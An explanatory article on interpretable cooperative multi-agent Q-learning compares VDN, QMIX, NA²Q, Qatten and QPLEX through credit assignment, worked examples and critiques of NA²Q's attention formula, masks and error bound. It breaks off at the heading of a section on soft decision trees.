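# Interpretable multi-agent Q-learning with additive attention models and soft decision trees

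## Why is it hard to tell which agent earned a shared reward?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do a job together. After each step, every agent gets the same reward, a number that is higher when the step went well. They get no other feedback. If three robots clear a warehouse floor and the reward is 10, the reward doesn't show whether one robot did all the work. Working out each agent's share is called credit assignment. A learning algorithm has to do this somehow, because an agent can improve only by finding out which of its own actions helped.

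Most Q-learning methods for teams make this division inside a neural network that people cannot read. Two designs from Nanjing University are meant to make it readable. *NA²Q* (Liu, Zhu and Chen, 2023) builds the team's value as a sum of small functions, each involving one agent or a pair of agents. *MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the neural networks with decision trees. Both designs modify the older methods VDN and QMIX, and it is hard to judge the improvement without knowing how those methods work.

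### One number for the whole team

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from football. Two players train with the number of goals as their team reward, and one becomes better at shooting. The weaker player's shots have much worse results on average, so it learns to avoid shooting and never catches up. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. They saw it in their own experiments when one central learner controlled both agents, and one agent became useful while the other stayed idle.

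Training each agent separately on the team reward causes different problems. An agent with a narrow view receives spurious rewards, which a teammate earned out of its sight, and wrongly credits them to whatever it was doing at the time. The teammates also change as they learn, so an action that used to work may stop working for reasons the agent cannot observe. A difference reward instead credits each agent with how much its own action changed the team's reward, but calculating it requires knowledge of the whole system, which is often unavailable.

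The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has $n$ agents and a true state $s$, for instance the position and health of every unit on a battlefield. At each step agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i$, which usually covers only part of the state, and picks an action $u_i$. Together the actions form the joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$. The world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ and the team receives a reward $r(s, \mathbf{u})$. Since one observation can leave out a great deal, each agent acts on its history $\tau_i$, the record of what it has observed and done so far. The team tries to maximise its expected return

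$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Observations, actions and histories all carry an agent's index. The reward has none, and that is the credit problem in notation.

### Learning a value for the team

Q-learning estimates, for each action in each situation, the return that follows from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. The learner then takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves during training that let it discover alternatives. In deep Q-learning a neural network with parameters $\theta$ produces the estimates. Applied to a team, the network estimates the joint action value $Q_{tot}$, the future team reward for a combination of everyone's actions. The algorithm draws past steps from a memory and compares each estimate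 with a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{u}'} Q_{tot}(s', \mathbf{u}'; \theta^-), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum \big(y - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{u}; \theta)\big)^2$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the parameters, which the algorithm updates only occasionally to keep the target stable. The difference inside the square is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the current estimate and one made a step later with more information. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best value at the next step is also 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then the target is 5.95 and the error is 0.95, so training raises the estimate slightly.

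Treating the team as one learner quickly becomes impractical because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and the maximum in the target ranges over all of them. An agent that sees only part of the state also can't directly use a value that depends on the full state.

Training and use need not happen under the same conditions, which offers a way round this problem. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training often takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the algorithm can read the full state and every agent's history. During the task, each agent has only its own history. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In value decomposition, each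 agent has a network that produces a value $Q_i(\tau_i, u_i)$ for each of its own actions, and a mixer combines the agents' values into $Q_{tot}$. The temporal-difference loss applies only to $Q_{tot}$, but its gradient passes back through the mixer into every agent's network, so a single team reward trains all the agents. After training, the mixer can be discarded and each agent keeps its own network, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes for VDN.

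For this to work, what is best for each agent by its own numbers has to be best for the team by the joint number. That is the individual-global-max requirement, IGM:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{u}} Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u}) = \Big(\arg\max_{u_1} Q_1(\tau_1, u_1), \; \dots, \; \arg\max_{u_n} Q_n(\tau_n, u_n)\Big)$$

The symbol $\arg\max$ means the action with the highest value, and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ means all the agents' histories together. Under IGM, if each agent picks the top entry in its own list, together they pick the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$, without exchanging messages. IGM also makes training practical, because the ten agents above need to search only ten lists of ten entries, a hundred numbers in all, to find the best of ten billion combinations. However, IGM does not guarantee that $Q_{tot}$ is accurate, so the action they agree on may not actually be the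 best one.

### VDN: a plain sum

The simplest mixer that satisfies IGM is addition. Value-decomposition networks, or VDN, the method of Sunehag and colleagues, set

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(\tau_1, u_1) + Q_2(\tau_2, u_2) + \dots + Q_n(\tau_n, u_n)$$

and a sum is largest when each of its parts is largest.

In a one-move game, two agents each choose A or B. The team gets 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ, and 8 if both choose B. When all four combinations are equally frequent, the least-squares fit of a sum to these rewards gives each agent a value of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. The four totals are then −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Both agents correctly prefer B, but the estimate for the best outcome is 6.5 instead of 8, because a sum cannot represent that B is worth much more when the other agent also plays it. In the VDN model, switching agent 1 from A to B always adds 4, which is the average of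 the 1 it really adds when the teammate plays A and the 7 it adds when the teammate plays B.

VDN trains all the agents on one error, that of the summed value $Q_{tot}$. At a given step, the gradient of the loss with respect to each $Q_i$ is therefore the same number, $-2(y - Q_{tot})$, whichever agent earned the reward. Credit is divided only over many steps, as each network learns how much of the team's return it can predict from its own agent's history and action. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as learning to assign credit according to how well an agent's state and action predict the global return. Prediction is a reasonable stand-in for earning, but an agent's history and action can also predict rewards that the agent did not help earn.

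The same totals can also come from different individual values. In the little game, adding 10 to both of agent 1's values and subtracting 10 from both of agent 2's leaves the totals, the choices and the loss unchanged, though agent 1 now has 13.25 for B and agent 2 has −6.75. Training from small initial weights is unlikely to reach these values, but nothing in the objective rules them out. The data determine the difference between the values of an agent's own actions (4 in both versions), but not how the overall level is split between agents. Sunehag and colleagues don't require the individual values to be action values for any particular reward. In *QMIX*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) remark that each $Q_i$ is strictly a utility, since by itself it does not estimate an expected return.

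### QMIX: a network that never turns downwards

Rashid and colleagues saw that IGM asks for much less than a sum. It is enough that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when one individual value rises and everything else stays fixed:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

The proof starts from any joint action and switches one agent at a time to the action with the highest $Q_i$. Each switch raises that agent's individual value or leaves it unchanged, so $Q_{tot}$ never falls. The joint action in which every agent takes its highest-valued action must therefore be a best joint action.

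QMIX's monotonic mixer is a small neural network that combines the individual values into $Q_{tot}$ through a hidden layer. All of its weights are zero or positive, which ensures the condition above. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, generate a new set of these weights for each global state, using an absolute-value function to keep them non-negative. The mixer doesn't take the state as a direct input because $Q_{tot}$ would then be unable to fall as a feature of the state rises, which it may need to do for a feature such as the enemy's health.

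A mixer with a single hidden unit is enough for the little game. Let each agent have the value 0 for A and 1 for B, and let

$$Q_{tot} = 1 + \mathrm{ELU}(7Q_1 + 7Q_2 - 7)$$

QMIX's hidden layer applies ELU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative $x$ into $e^x - 1$. If both agents choose A, the bracket is −7 and $Q_{tot}$ is about 0.001. If they differ, the bracket is 0 and $Q_{tot}$ is 1. If both choose B, the bracket is 7 and $Q_{tot}$ is 8. All the weights are positive, IGM holds, and the values are correct to within a thousandth.

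Rashid and colleagues trained both methods on a game with these payoffs in its second step, and the learned values came out close to the hand calculation:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | True reward | Best possible sum | VDN as trained | QMIX as trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

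In the first step, agent 1 chose between this game and another that gave a reward of 7 whatever the agents did. VDN estimated the best reward in this game at 6.51, so its team took the 7. The QMIX team chose this game and earned 8.

QMIX's monotonic mixer also has limits. If the reward for A, A changes from 0 to 2, agent 1's better action becomes A when its teammate plays A and B when its teammate plays B. No single ranking of agent 1's actions fits both cases, so no monotonic mixer can represent the game exactly. QMIX still finds the best joint action here, but its values for the other combinations are inaccurate.

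### Where the reading stops

The formula does not give agent 1 a definite share of the 8. Both agents have an individual value of 1, but these values do not show how much of the 8 each agent earned. Agent 1's switch from A to B is worth 1 or 7, depending on what agent 2 does. Multiplying each agent's value by its weight gives 7 + 7 = 14, and the remaining −6 comes from two constants that belong to neither agent. The hidden unit adds the two agents' values and then applies a nonlinear function to the sum, so no term in the result belongs to agent 1 alone. In the 2020 StarCraft experiments by Rashid and colleagues, QMIX had 32 such units, each combining the values of all the agents, with new weights at every state. Liu and colleagues object in the NA²Q paper that QMIX does not explicitly show its credit assignment and that methods of this type entangle the agents' interactions in hidden layers.

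A trained QMIX mixer usually entangles the agents' contributions less than its architecture allows. The 2018 QMIX paper argued that nonlinear mixing was necessary on maps with mixed unit types. In 2020, Rashid and colleagues plotted the learned mixing functions on two StarCraft maps and found them close to linear almost everywhere. On one map the function curved only near the end of a 53-step battle, and on the other it hardly curved. They then removed the nonlinearity from the network and kept two linear layers, which recovered most of QMIX's performance. A single linear layer, which can represent exactly the same functions, did worse on two of the three maps they tried. They attribute this difference to two layers making the same linear function easier to learn.

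For much of a battle, then, a trained QMIX mixer behaves like a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights that depend on the state. An analyst could recover those weights by probing the network at each step, but they can't be read off directly, and nobody knows in advance at which steps the linear approximation will fail. The finding suggests that a more readable mixer, built as a weighted sum, need not perform much worse on these games.

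Probing a finished network in this way produces a post hoc explanation, meaning one made after the fact. Other post hoc methods include training a decision tree to imitate a network and estimating Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for splitting a joint payoff. A model is intrinsically interpretable, or readable by construction, when people inspect the same computation that produces the decision. This is true of VDN's mixer but not of the networks that feed it, which MIXRTs is designed to replace as well.

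Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found post hoc methods unstable, said they require a lot of computation, and showed that they often misrepresent the model. They also argue that a model trained to imitate another may perform poorly in complex tasks. The MIXRTs paper similarly argues that simple trees often cannot mimic the original policy accurately. These critics are proposing an alternative, but it is easy to accept their basic point that a copy can differ from the original. A model that is readable by construction avoids that risk, and its explanation is faithful in the sense that it matches what the model computes. The numbers in that explanation still may not measure what an agent did for the team. In VDN, for example, every term belongs to one agent, but one could move 10 points from one agent to the other without changing anything the team does.

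### The games

The NA²Q and MIXRTs experiments use three test environments between them.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level, and an agent needs help to collect food above its own level. Liu and colleagues use a 10 by 10 grid in which each agent sees only the 5 by 5 block around itself. Agents can move in four directions, eat or do nothing. Successful eating brings a positive reward, and every other step brings a penalty of 0.002. The score is the total reward in an episode.

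In the usual form of Spread, one of the test tasks for MIXRTs, several agents move on a plane towards a set of landmarks. They share a reward that is higher the better they cover the landmarks and lower when they collide. Two agents that head for the same landmark leave another uncovered, so whether one agent's move is good depends on where the others go.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is the main benchmark for these methods. In small StarCraft II battles, a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, while the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Under the rules described by Rashid and colleagues (2020), an agent sees units within a distance of nine and can shoot within a distance of six, and it cannot tell a teammate out of sight from a dead one. It can move in four directions, attack a chosen enemy or stop, which gives it 7 to 70 possible actions depending on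 the map. The whole team shares the default reward, which counts damage dealt and enemies killed, with a bonus for victory. The score is the share of test battles won, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

The 14 maps fall into three difficulty classes, which reflect how well the algorithms of the time did on them. In the names, m stands for Marines, s for Stalkers, z for Zealots, c for Colossi, h for Hydralisks and zg for Zerglings.

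| Class | Map | Learning team | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | `2s_vs_1sc` | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler |
| Easy | `2s3z` | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same |
| Easy | `3s5z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| Easy | `1c3s5z` | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| Easy | `10m_vs_11m` | 10 Marines | 11 Marines |
| Hard | `2c_vs_64zg` | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings |
| Hard | `bane_vs_bane` | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same |
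| Hard | `5m_vs_6m` | 5 Marines | 6 Marines |
| Hard | `3s_vs_5z` | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots |
| Super Hard | `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots |
| Super Hard | `27m_vs_30m` | 27 Marines | 30 Marines |
| Super Hard | `6h_vs_8z` | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots |
| Super Hard | `MMM2` | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines |
| Super Hard | `corridor` | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings |

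In the 2020 experiments, QMIX won more than 95% of test battles on every Easy map and made real progress on only two of the five Super Hard maps.

Credit is hard to assign even in a small fight like the one on the map `3s_vs_5z`, where three Stalkers face five Zealots. Zealots are strong against Stalkers, so the Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means keeping the Zealots chasing them just out of reach and killing them one at a time. This takes a hundred steps or more. A Stalker that is leading Zealots away deals no damage, so the reward at that moment comes from its teammates' shots, but those teammates might already be dead if it had not drawn the Zealots away.

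## How does an additive attention model divide the team's value?

Like VDN and QMIX, NA²Q trains its agents through a mixer. The mixer is a sum of a baseline and terms that each belong to one agent or one pair of agents. Statisticians have used such sums since the 1980s for predictions that people need to check.

### Additive models

A linear model might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, then adding both to a base price. Anyone can read such a model, but it forces every input to have a straight-line effect. The generalised additive model, which Hastie and Tibshirani described in 1986, lets each effect be a curve:

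$$y = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ are called shape functions. A plot of the shape function for age shows how much the model adds or subtracts for a house of any age, regardless of the house's size. This makes the model easy to read, but a sum of separate curves cannot represent a garden adding more to the price in a city than in a village. In 2013 Lou and colleagues therefore added functions of two inputs, which can be read as heat maps with one input along each axis and the output as a colour. A function of three inputs cannot be plotted as simply.

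Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, used a small neural network as the shape function for each input. Each network has one input and one output, so a plot of its curve shows everything it does, even though nobody can interpret its individual weights. Agarwal and colleagues found these models more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best existing additive models. Because the networks learn by gradient descent, they can also be trained together with other networks in one system.

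NA²Q feeds the individual action values $Q_i$ into an additive model of this kind, so the model's curves show how the team's value depends on each agent's $Q_i$. Ordinary neural networks produce the $Q_i$, so the curves don't show how the team's value depends on anything in the game, such as a unit's health.

### One pass through the model

At each step, every agent's network takes in the agent's current observation, its previous action and a memory of 64 numbers from the step before. The network's core is a gated recurrent unit, a standard component that learns what to keep in the memory. The network outputs a value $Q_i$ for each action, and the mixer receives the value of the action the agent took.

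The mixer has a function $f_i(Q_i)$ for every agent and a function $f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)$ for every pair. Liu and colleagues build each function from three layers of 8, 4 and 1 units, with ELU after the first two. They replace every weight with its absolute value, as in QMIX. QMIX's weights change with the state, but these stay fixed after training, so each function is a single curve or surface.

What changes from step to step is the credit weight $\alpha$ that multiplies each function. The model calculates the credit weights by attention, a method that scores how well two sets of numbers match. One set comes from the global state and the other from encoded versions of the agents' histories. A softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight is positive and together they add up to 1. The joint action value is

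$$Q_{tot} = f_0(s) + \sum_i \alpha_i f_i(Q_i) + \sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ij} f_{ij}(Q_i, Q_j)$$

where $f_0(s)$ is a baseline that depends only on the state.

In this example, three agents' chosen actions have the values 3, 1 and 2. To keep the arithmetic short, the example replaces the three trained layers with the function $\mathrm{ELU}(Q_i - 1)$ for each agent and $2\,\mathrm{ELU}(Q_i + Q_j - 4)$ for each pair. The baseline is 0.5, and the table gives the attention scores.

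| Term | Output of its function | Attention score | Credit weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.193 | 0.385 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.524 | 1.048 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | −1.264 | 0 | 0.071 | −0.090 |

The contributions and the baseline add up to 1.914. A credit weight is different from a contribution. Agent 2, agent 3 and the pair of agents 2 and 3 all have a weight of 0.071, but one contributes nothing, one adds to the total and one lowers it.

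If agent 1 takes a different action, with a value of 2 instead of 3, the credit weights stay the same, because they depend on the state and the histories and not on the agents' current actions. Agent 1's own term falls by 0.193, its pair term with agent 3 falls from 1.048 to 0, and its pair term with agent 2 falls from 0 to −0.090. The total drops by 1.330. Most of this drop comes from the pair term with agent 3, which also depends on agent 3's value. Liu and colleagues write that an individual value influences the prediction independently of the other values, which is true of the single-agent functions but not of the pair functions.

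The published formula for the credit weights has a gap in it:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp\big((w_z z)^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(w_s s)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp\big((w_z z)^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(w_s s)\big)}$$

Here $z$ holds the encoded histories of all the agents, $w_z$ and $w_s$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The numerator does not contain the index $k$, which should pick out one of the $m$ terms. Taken literally, the formula makes all the exponentials equal and gives every term the weight $1/m$ at every step, or 1/6 for three agents. The trained model probably does not work that way, because Liu and colleagues report that performance fell noticeably when they removed the attention, and removing a constant should have changed little. A separate $w_z$ for each term would fix the formula, but the paper does not specify one. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable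 Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares two authors with NA²Q, has the same gap in its formula.

Training uses the temporal-difference error, with a target computed by double Q-learning. The current network picks the best joint action at the next step, and an older copy of the network estimates that action's value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates.

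### What the mixer can represent

NA²Q satisfies IGM for the same reason as QMIX. The slope of the joint value with respect to one agent's value is

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} = \alpha_i f_i'(Q_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} \frac{\partial f_{ij}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

The softmax makes every $\alpha$ positive. The weights inside the functions are all nonnegative and ELU never decreases as its input rises, so the functions' slopes cannot be negative. The baseline and the credit weights do not depend on the current actions. The proof for QMIX therefore applies unchanged.

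This also makes NA²Q a monotonic mixer, so it cannot represent anything outside that class. In the small game with a reward of 2 for A, A, each agent's better action depends on its teammate's choice, so NA²Q, like QMIX, cannot fit all four rewards.

The choice of layers narrows the range further. ELU never becomes less steep as its input rises, so with non-negative weights, a rise in one agent's value can strengthen the other agent's effect on a pair function or leave it unchanged, but never weaken it. This suits tasks in which agents need each other, but not tasks that either agent could do alone. Suppose two agents stand next to food that each could collect alone, and the team gets 1 if at least one of them eats and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally frequent, NA²Q's best fit at a given state is 0.25 when neither eats, 0.75 when one does and 1.25 when both do, the same as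 the fit from VDN's plain sum. The pair function can't improve on this because the second eater adds nothing to the reward, and the function can't reduce one agent's effect when the other's value rises.

QMIX has this restriction too, but people don't use its network to interpret how agents interact. They do use NA²Q's heat maps for this, and those maps can show two agents' values reinforcing each other but never one agent making the other redundant.

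Stopping at pairs makes NA²Q less accurate when a task needs three agents at once. Suppose a team of three earns 1 only if all of them choose B, and all eight combinations are equally frequent. The best fit under NA²Q's constraints is then 0.8 when all three choose B, 0.2 when two do and −0.1 otherwise. QMIX can get arbitrarily close to the true rewards, because a single hidden unit can add up the values of all three agents before applying its activation function.

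### Other mixers in the same expansion

Liu and colleagues derive their mixer from a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a polynomial around a chosen point:

$$Q_{tot} = f_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i Q_i + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} Q_i Q_j + \dots$$

The order of a term is the number of agents' values in it. Liu and colleagues replace the products of agents' values with trainable shape functions and keep only the first- and second-order terms. VDN has only first-order terms, each with weight 1. QMIX amounts to a single term of order $n$, a function of all the agents' values together.

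Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Qatten*, use attention but argue that first-order terms are enough. Their mixer is

$$Q_{tot} \approx c(s) + \sum_{h} w_h(s) \sum_i \lambda_{i,h} Q_i, \qquad \lambda_{i,h} \propto \exp\big(e_i^\top W_{k,h}^\top W_{q,h}\, e_s\big)$$

where $e_s$ encodes the state, $e_i$ encodes agent $i$'s own features, such as its position, and $c(s)$ is a baseline. The index $h$ runs over four attention heads, each with its own learned matrices $W$ and a non-negative weight $w_h$ that depends on the state. The weight $w_h$ is there because attention weights that add up to 1 would otherwise restrict how large or small $Q_{tot}$ can be. In NA²Q the shape functions can do the scaling. The agent's index appears in Qatten's formula, so it is clear how the weights come to differ between agents. For each agent, the weights from all the heads combine into a single multiplier,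 which makes the mixer a weighted sum that people can read directly.

The case against pair terms rests on what happens near the best joint action. Write each value as its peak plus a small deviation, $Q_i = a_i + x_i$. Then

$$Q_i Q_j = a_i Q_j + a_j Q_i - a_i a_j + x_i x_j$$

Everything except $x_i x_j$ is linear in the individual values, and $x_i x_j$ is tiny when both deviations are small. Yang and colleagues prove their theorem for continuous actions, where an agent can deviate slightly from its best action. A StarCraft unit chooses between separate actions, and the next-best one may be much worse. If each agent's best action is worth 3 and both take actions worth 2, the product is 4 and the linear approximation is 3. With actions worth 0, the product is 0 and the approximation is −9. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether interactions between pairs of agents matter in these games,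 although the nearly linear functions that Rashid and colleagues found in trained QMIX mixers are evidence in Qatten's favour.

QPLEX, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, goes beyond monotonic mixers. It calculates

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i + \sum_i (\lambda_i - 1) A_i$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the value of the chosen action minus the value of the agent's best action, so it is zero for the best action and negative for a worse one. The positive weight $\lambda_i$ can depend on the whole joint action. Because the weights are positive, no other joint action can have a higher value than the one in which every agent takes its best action, so IGM holds. The slides for *QPLEX* include a theorem that the method can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM.

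The game with a reward of 2 for A, A shows the difference. Give each agent a value of 3 for A and 4 for B. When both choose B, the total is 8. When only one chooses A, a weight of 7 on its advantage of −1 reduces the total to 1. When both choose A, a weight of 3 on each advantage reduces it to 2. All four totals are correct, but the weight on agent 1's term depends on agent 2's simultaneous action, so no fixed multiplier can represent agent 1's credit across the joint actions. Liu and colleagues classify QPLEX as first-order terms plus a function of order $n$ that rises with every individual value. This understates what QPLEX can represent, since it fits this game and no such function can.

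| Mixer | Orders | Weights on the terms | Can it fit the game with 2 for A, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 1 | All equal to 1 | No |
| Qatten | 1 | Attention, one combined multiplier per agent | No |
| NA²Q | 1 and 2 | Attention, one weight per agent and pair | No |
| QMIX | $n$ | Inside a network that mixes all the agents | No |
| QPLEX | 1 and $n$ | Depend on the joint action | Yes |

### How many terms there are to read

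A team of $n$ agents has $n$ single-agent terms and $n(n-1)/2$ pair terms. Three agents have 6 terms, which a person can follow through a battle. Ten agents, the largest team in the NA²Q experiments (on the map `MMM2`), have 55 terms, or 10 curves and 45 heat maps, each with a credit weight that changes at every step. Adding every group of three would bring the ten-agent total to 175, and including groups of every size would bring it to 1,023.

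Computing the pair terms takes little computation. If every unit has an additive constant, a single-agent function has 57 parameters and a pair function has 65, so ten agents need about 3,500 in all. Reading the terms is harder. Liu and colleagues stop at pairs because functions of three or more inputs are hard to draw and higher orders take more computation. For large teams, they suggest later work could group similar terms.

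Xu and colleagues avoid the explosion by giving up separate terms. Their mixer is a weighted sum of continued fractions of the form

$$\frac{1}{w_1 Q + \dfrac{1}{w_2 Q + \cdots}}$$

in which each $w Q$ is a weighted sum of all the agents' values. A deeper fraction can represent interactions among more agents, and its cost grows only in proportion to the size of the team. To find the interaction between two particular agents, though, an analyst has to expand the fraction into a power series and look up the coefficient of their product. The model no longer contains a curve or heat map for them.

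### What the observation masks show

To calculate the credit weights, NA²Q needs a compact version of each agent's history, which it gets from a variational auto-encoder. This consists of an encoder network that compresses the input to a few numbers and a decoder network that expands them again. The encoder calculates a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ from the history $\tau_i$, and the model draws $z_i = \mu + \sigma\nu$, where $\nu$ is random noise. Sampling this way lets gradients pass back through $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

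An ordinary decoder would try to reproduce the observation from $z_i$. The decoder in NA²Q outputs a mask $M_i$ instead, with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry in the observation. The model multiplies the observation by the mask, entry by entry, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \sum_i \lVert o_i - M_i \odot o_i \rVert_2^2 + D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) + \sum_i \lVert M_i \rVert_1$$

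The first part is small when the masked observation is close to the original, which favours mask entries near 1. The second part measures how far the distribution of $z_i$ is from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much detail the encoder can store. The third part is the sum of the mask entries, which favours entries near 0. Liu and colleagues add 0.1 times this three-part loss to the temporal-difference loss and train everything together.

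They interpret a high mask entry as a sign that the agent is attending to that part of its observation when it decides. The loss gives little reason to believe this, since neither the action nor $Q_i$ appears in it. For one entry with observed value $o$ and mask value $m$, the parts that involve the mask come to $o^2(1-m)^2 + m$. This is smallest at

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{2o^2} \quad \text{if } o^2 > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad m = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

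An entry of 0.5 gets a mask value of 0, an entry of 1 gets 0.5 and an entry of 3 gets 0.94. Under this loss alone, the mask highlights the large numbers in the observation, whether or not they matter to the decision. If a game codes an empty square as 0 and a food item by its level, the mask will tend to highlight the food even for an agent that ignores it.

A trained decoder won't reach these values exactly, because it has to work from the compressed history. The temporal-difference error also trains the encoder through the credit weights, so $z_i$ may well carry information that matters to the team's value. But the mask is not an input to the agent's action values or the credit weights, so deleting the decoder after training would not change any actions.

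### The causal argument

Liu and colleagues also give a causal reason for using the histories. Many earlier mixers calculate credit weights from the global state alone. Following earlier work by Li and colleagues on deconfounded value decomposition, they argue that a confounder creates a spurious link between the state and $Q_{tot}$. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which can make them vary together even if neither affects the other. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even though the drug helps. Backdoor adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients of equal severity and then averaging over the severity levels in the whole population. In NA²Q's version the encoded histories $z$ take the place of severity:

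$$P(Q_{tot} \mid I(s)) = \sum_z P(Q_{tot} \mid s, z)\, P(z)$$

where $I(s)$ stands for an intervention on the state.

The formula is valid only if $z$ satisfies the backdoor criterion, a requirement that *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) states explicitly when it uses the same adjustment. The variables in $z$ must block every path that runs through a common cause, and none of them may be an effect of the variable being intervened on. The histories fail the second condition under the paper's own model of the task, in which each agent's observation comes from the current state. The first condition is impossible to check because Liu and colleagues do not identify the confounder. Xu and colleagues later describe the global state as the unobserved confounder, a common cause of the global state and the joint value. But the global state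 cannot cause itself, and it is observed, since the mixer receives it as an input.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) shows that adding histories does not always remove confounding in a team. When a shared intention drives several agents at once, it links one agent's action to the outcome through its teammates' simultaneous actions. Conditioning on the agent's history cannot block this path because the history does not yet include those actions. The analysis concerns the effect of one agent's action, not the effect of the state, so it applies to NA²Q only by analogy.

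In any case, NA²Q's mixer does not carry out the adjustment. The sum over $z$ would average over histories from many situations, including ones that did not occur together with the present state. The mixer instead calculates one set of weights from the current step's histories alone. These histories give it more information, which may well produce better weights, but they do not give the credits a causal meaning.

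### What the error bound covers

Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound for the enriched expansion. Regret here means extra prediction error, not lost reward. Let $\widehat{Q}_{tot}$ be the model that best fits $b$ samples and $Q^\star_{tot}$ the best possible polynomial expansion. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the expected loss of $\widehat{Q}_{tot}$ exceeds that of $Q^\star_{tot}$ by at most

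$$2B_\lambda \Big(\sum_{l=1}^{n} B_a^{\,l}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{b}} + \frac{C_1}{C_2}\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{-\rho_l^{\eta}} + 2(\sqrt{2}+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{b}}$$

The constants $B_\lambda$ and $B_a$ limit the size of the coefficients. The middle part is the error from keeping only $\rho_l$ components of the interactions of order $l$, and the constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\eta$ describe how fast the components shrink.

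The proof assumes that they fall exponentially, that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, and that all samples come from one fixed distribution. Q-learning fits these assumptions badly, since the squared temporal-difference error can exceed 1 and both the data and the targets change as the agents learn. The bound also covers an expansion up to order $n$, while the trained model stops at order two. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 32 samples, the number of episodes in a training batch, the last part of the bound alone is 1.64, which exceeds the assumed maximum loss of 1. It falls to 0.13 with 5,000 independent samples.

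Even where its assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the total, $Q_{tot}$. Two models that give the same $Q_{tot}$ at every step satisfy the bound equally well, even if they divide that total differently among agents and pairs.

### The networks behind the values

The additive model takes the individual action values as inputs, so it cannot explain where they come from. A recurrent network computes each value using a 64-number memory that nobody can interpret. The additive model's curves and credit weights help shape these networks during training, but the agents act without the mixer in battle. The curves and weights can show that the team's estimated value was higher because agent 2's retreat had a high value, but not which Zealot or earlier moment in the fight caused that high value.

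## How can soft decision trees replace the networks?

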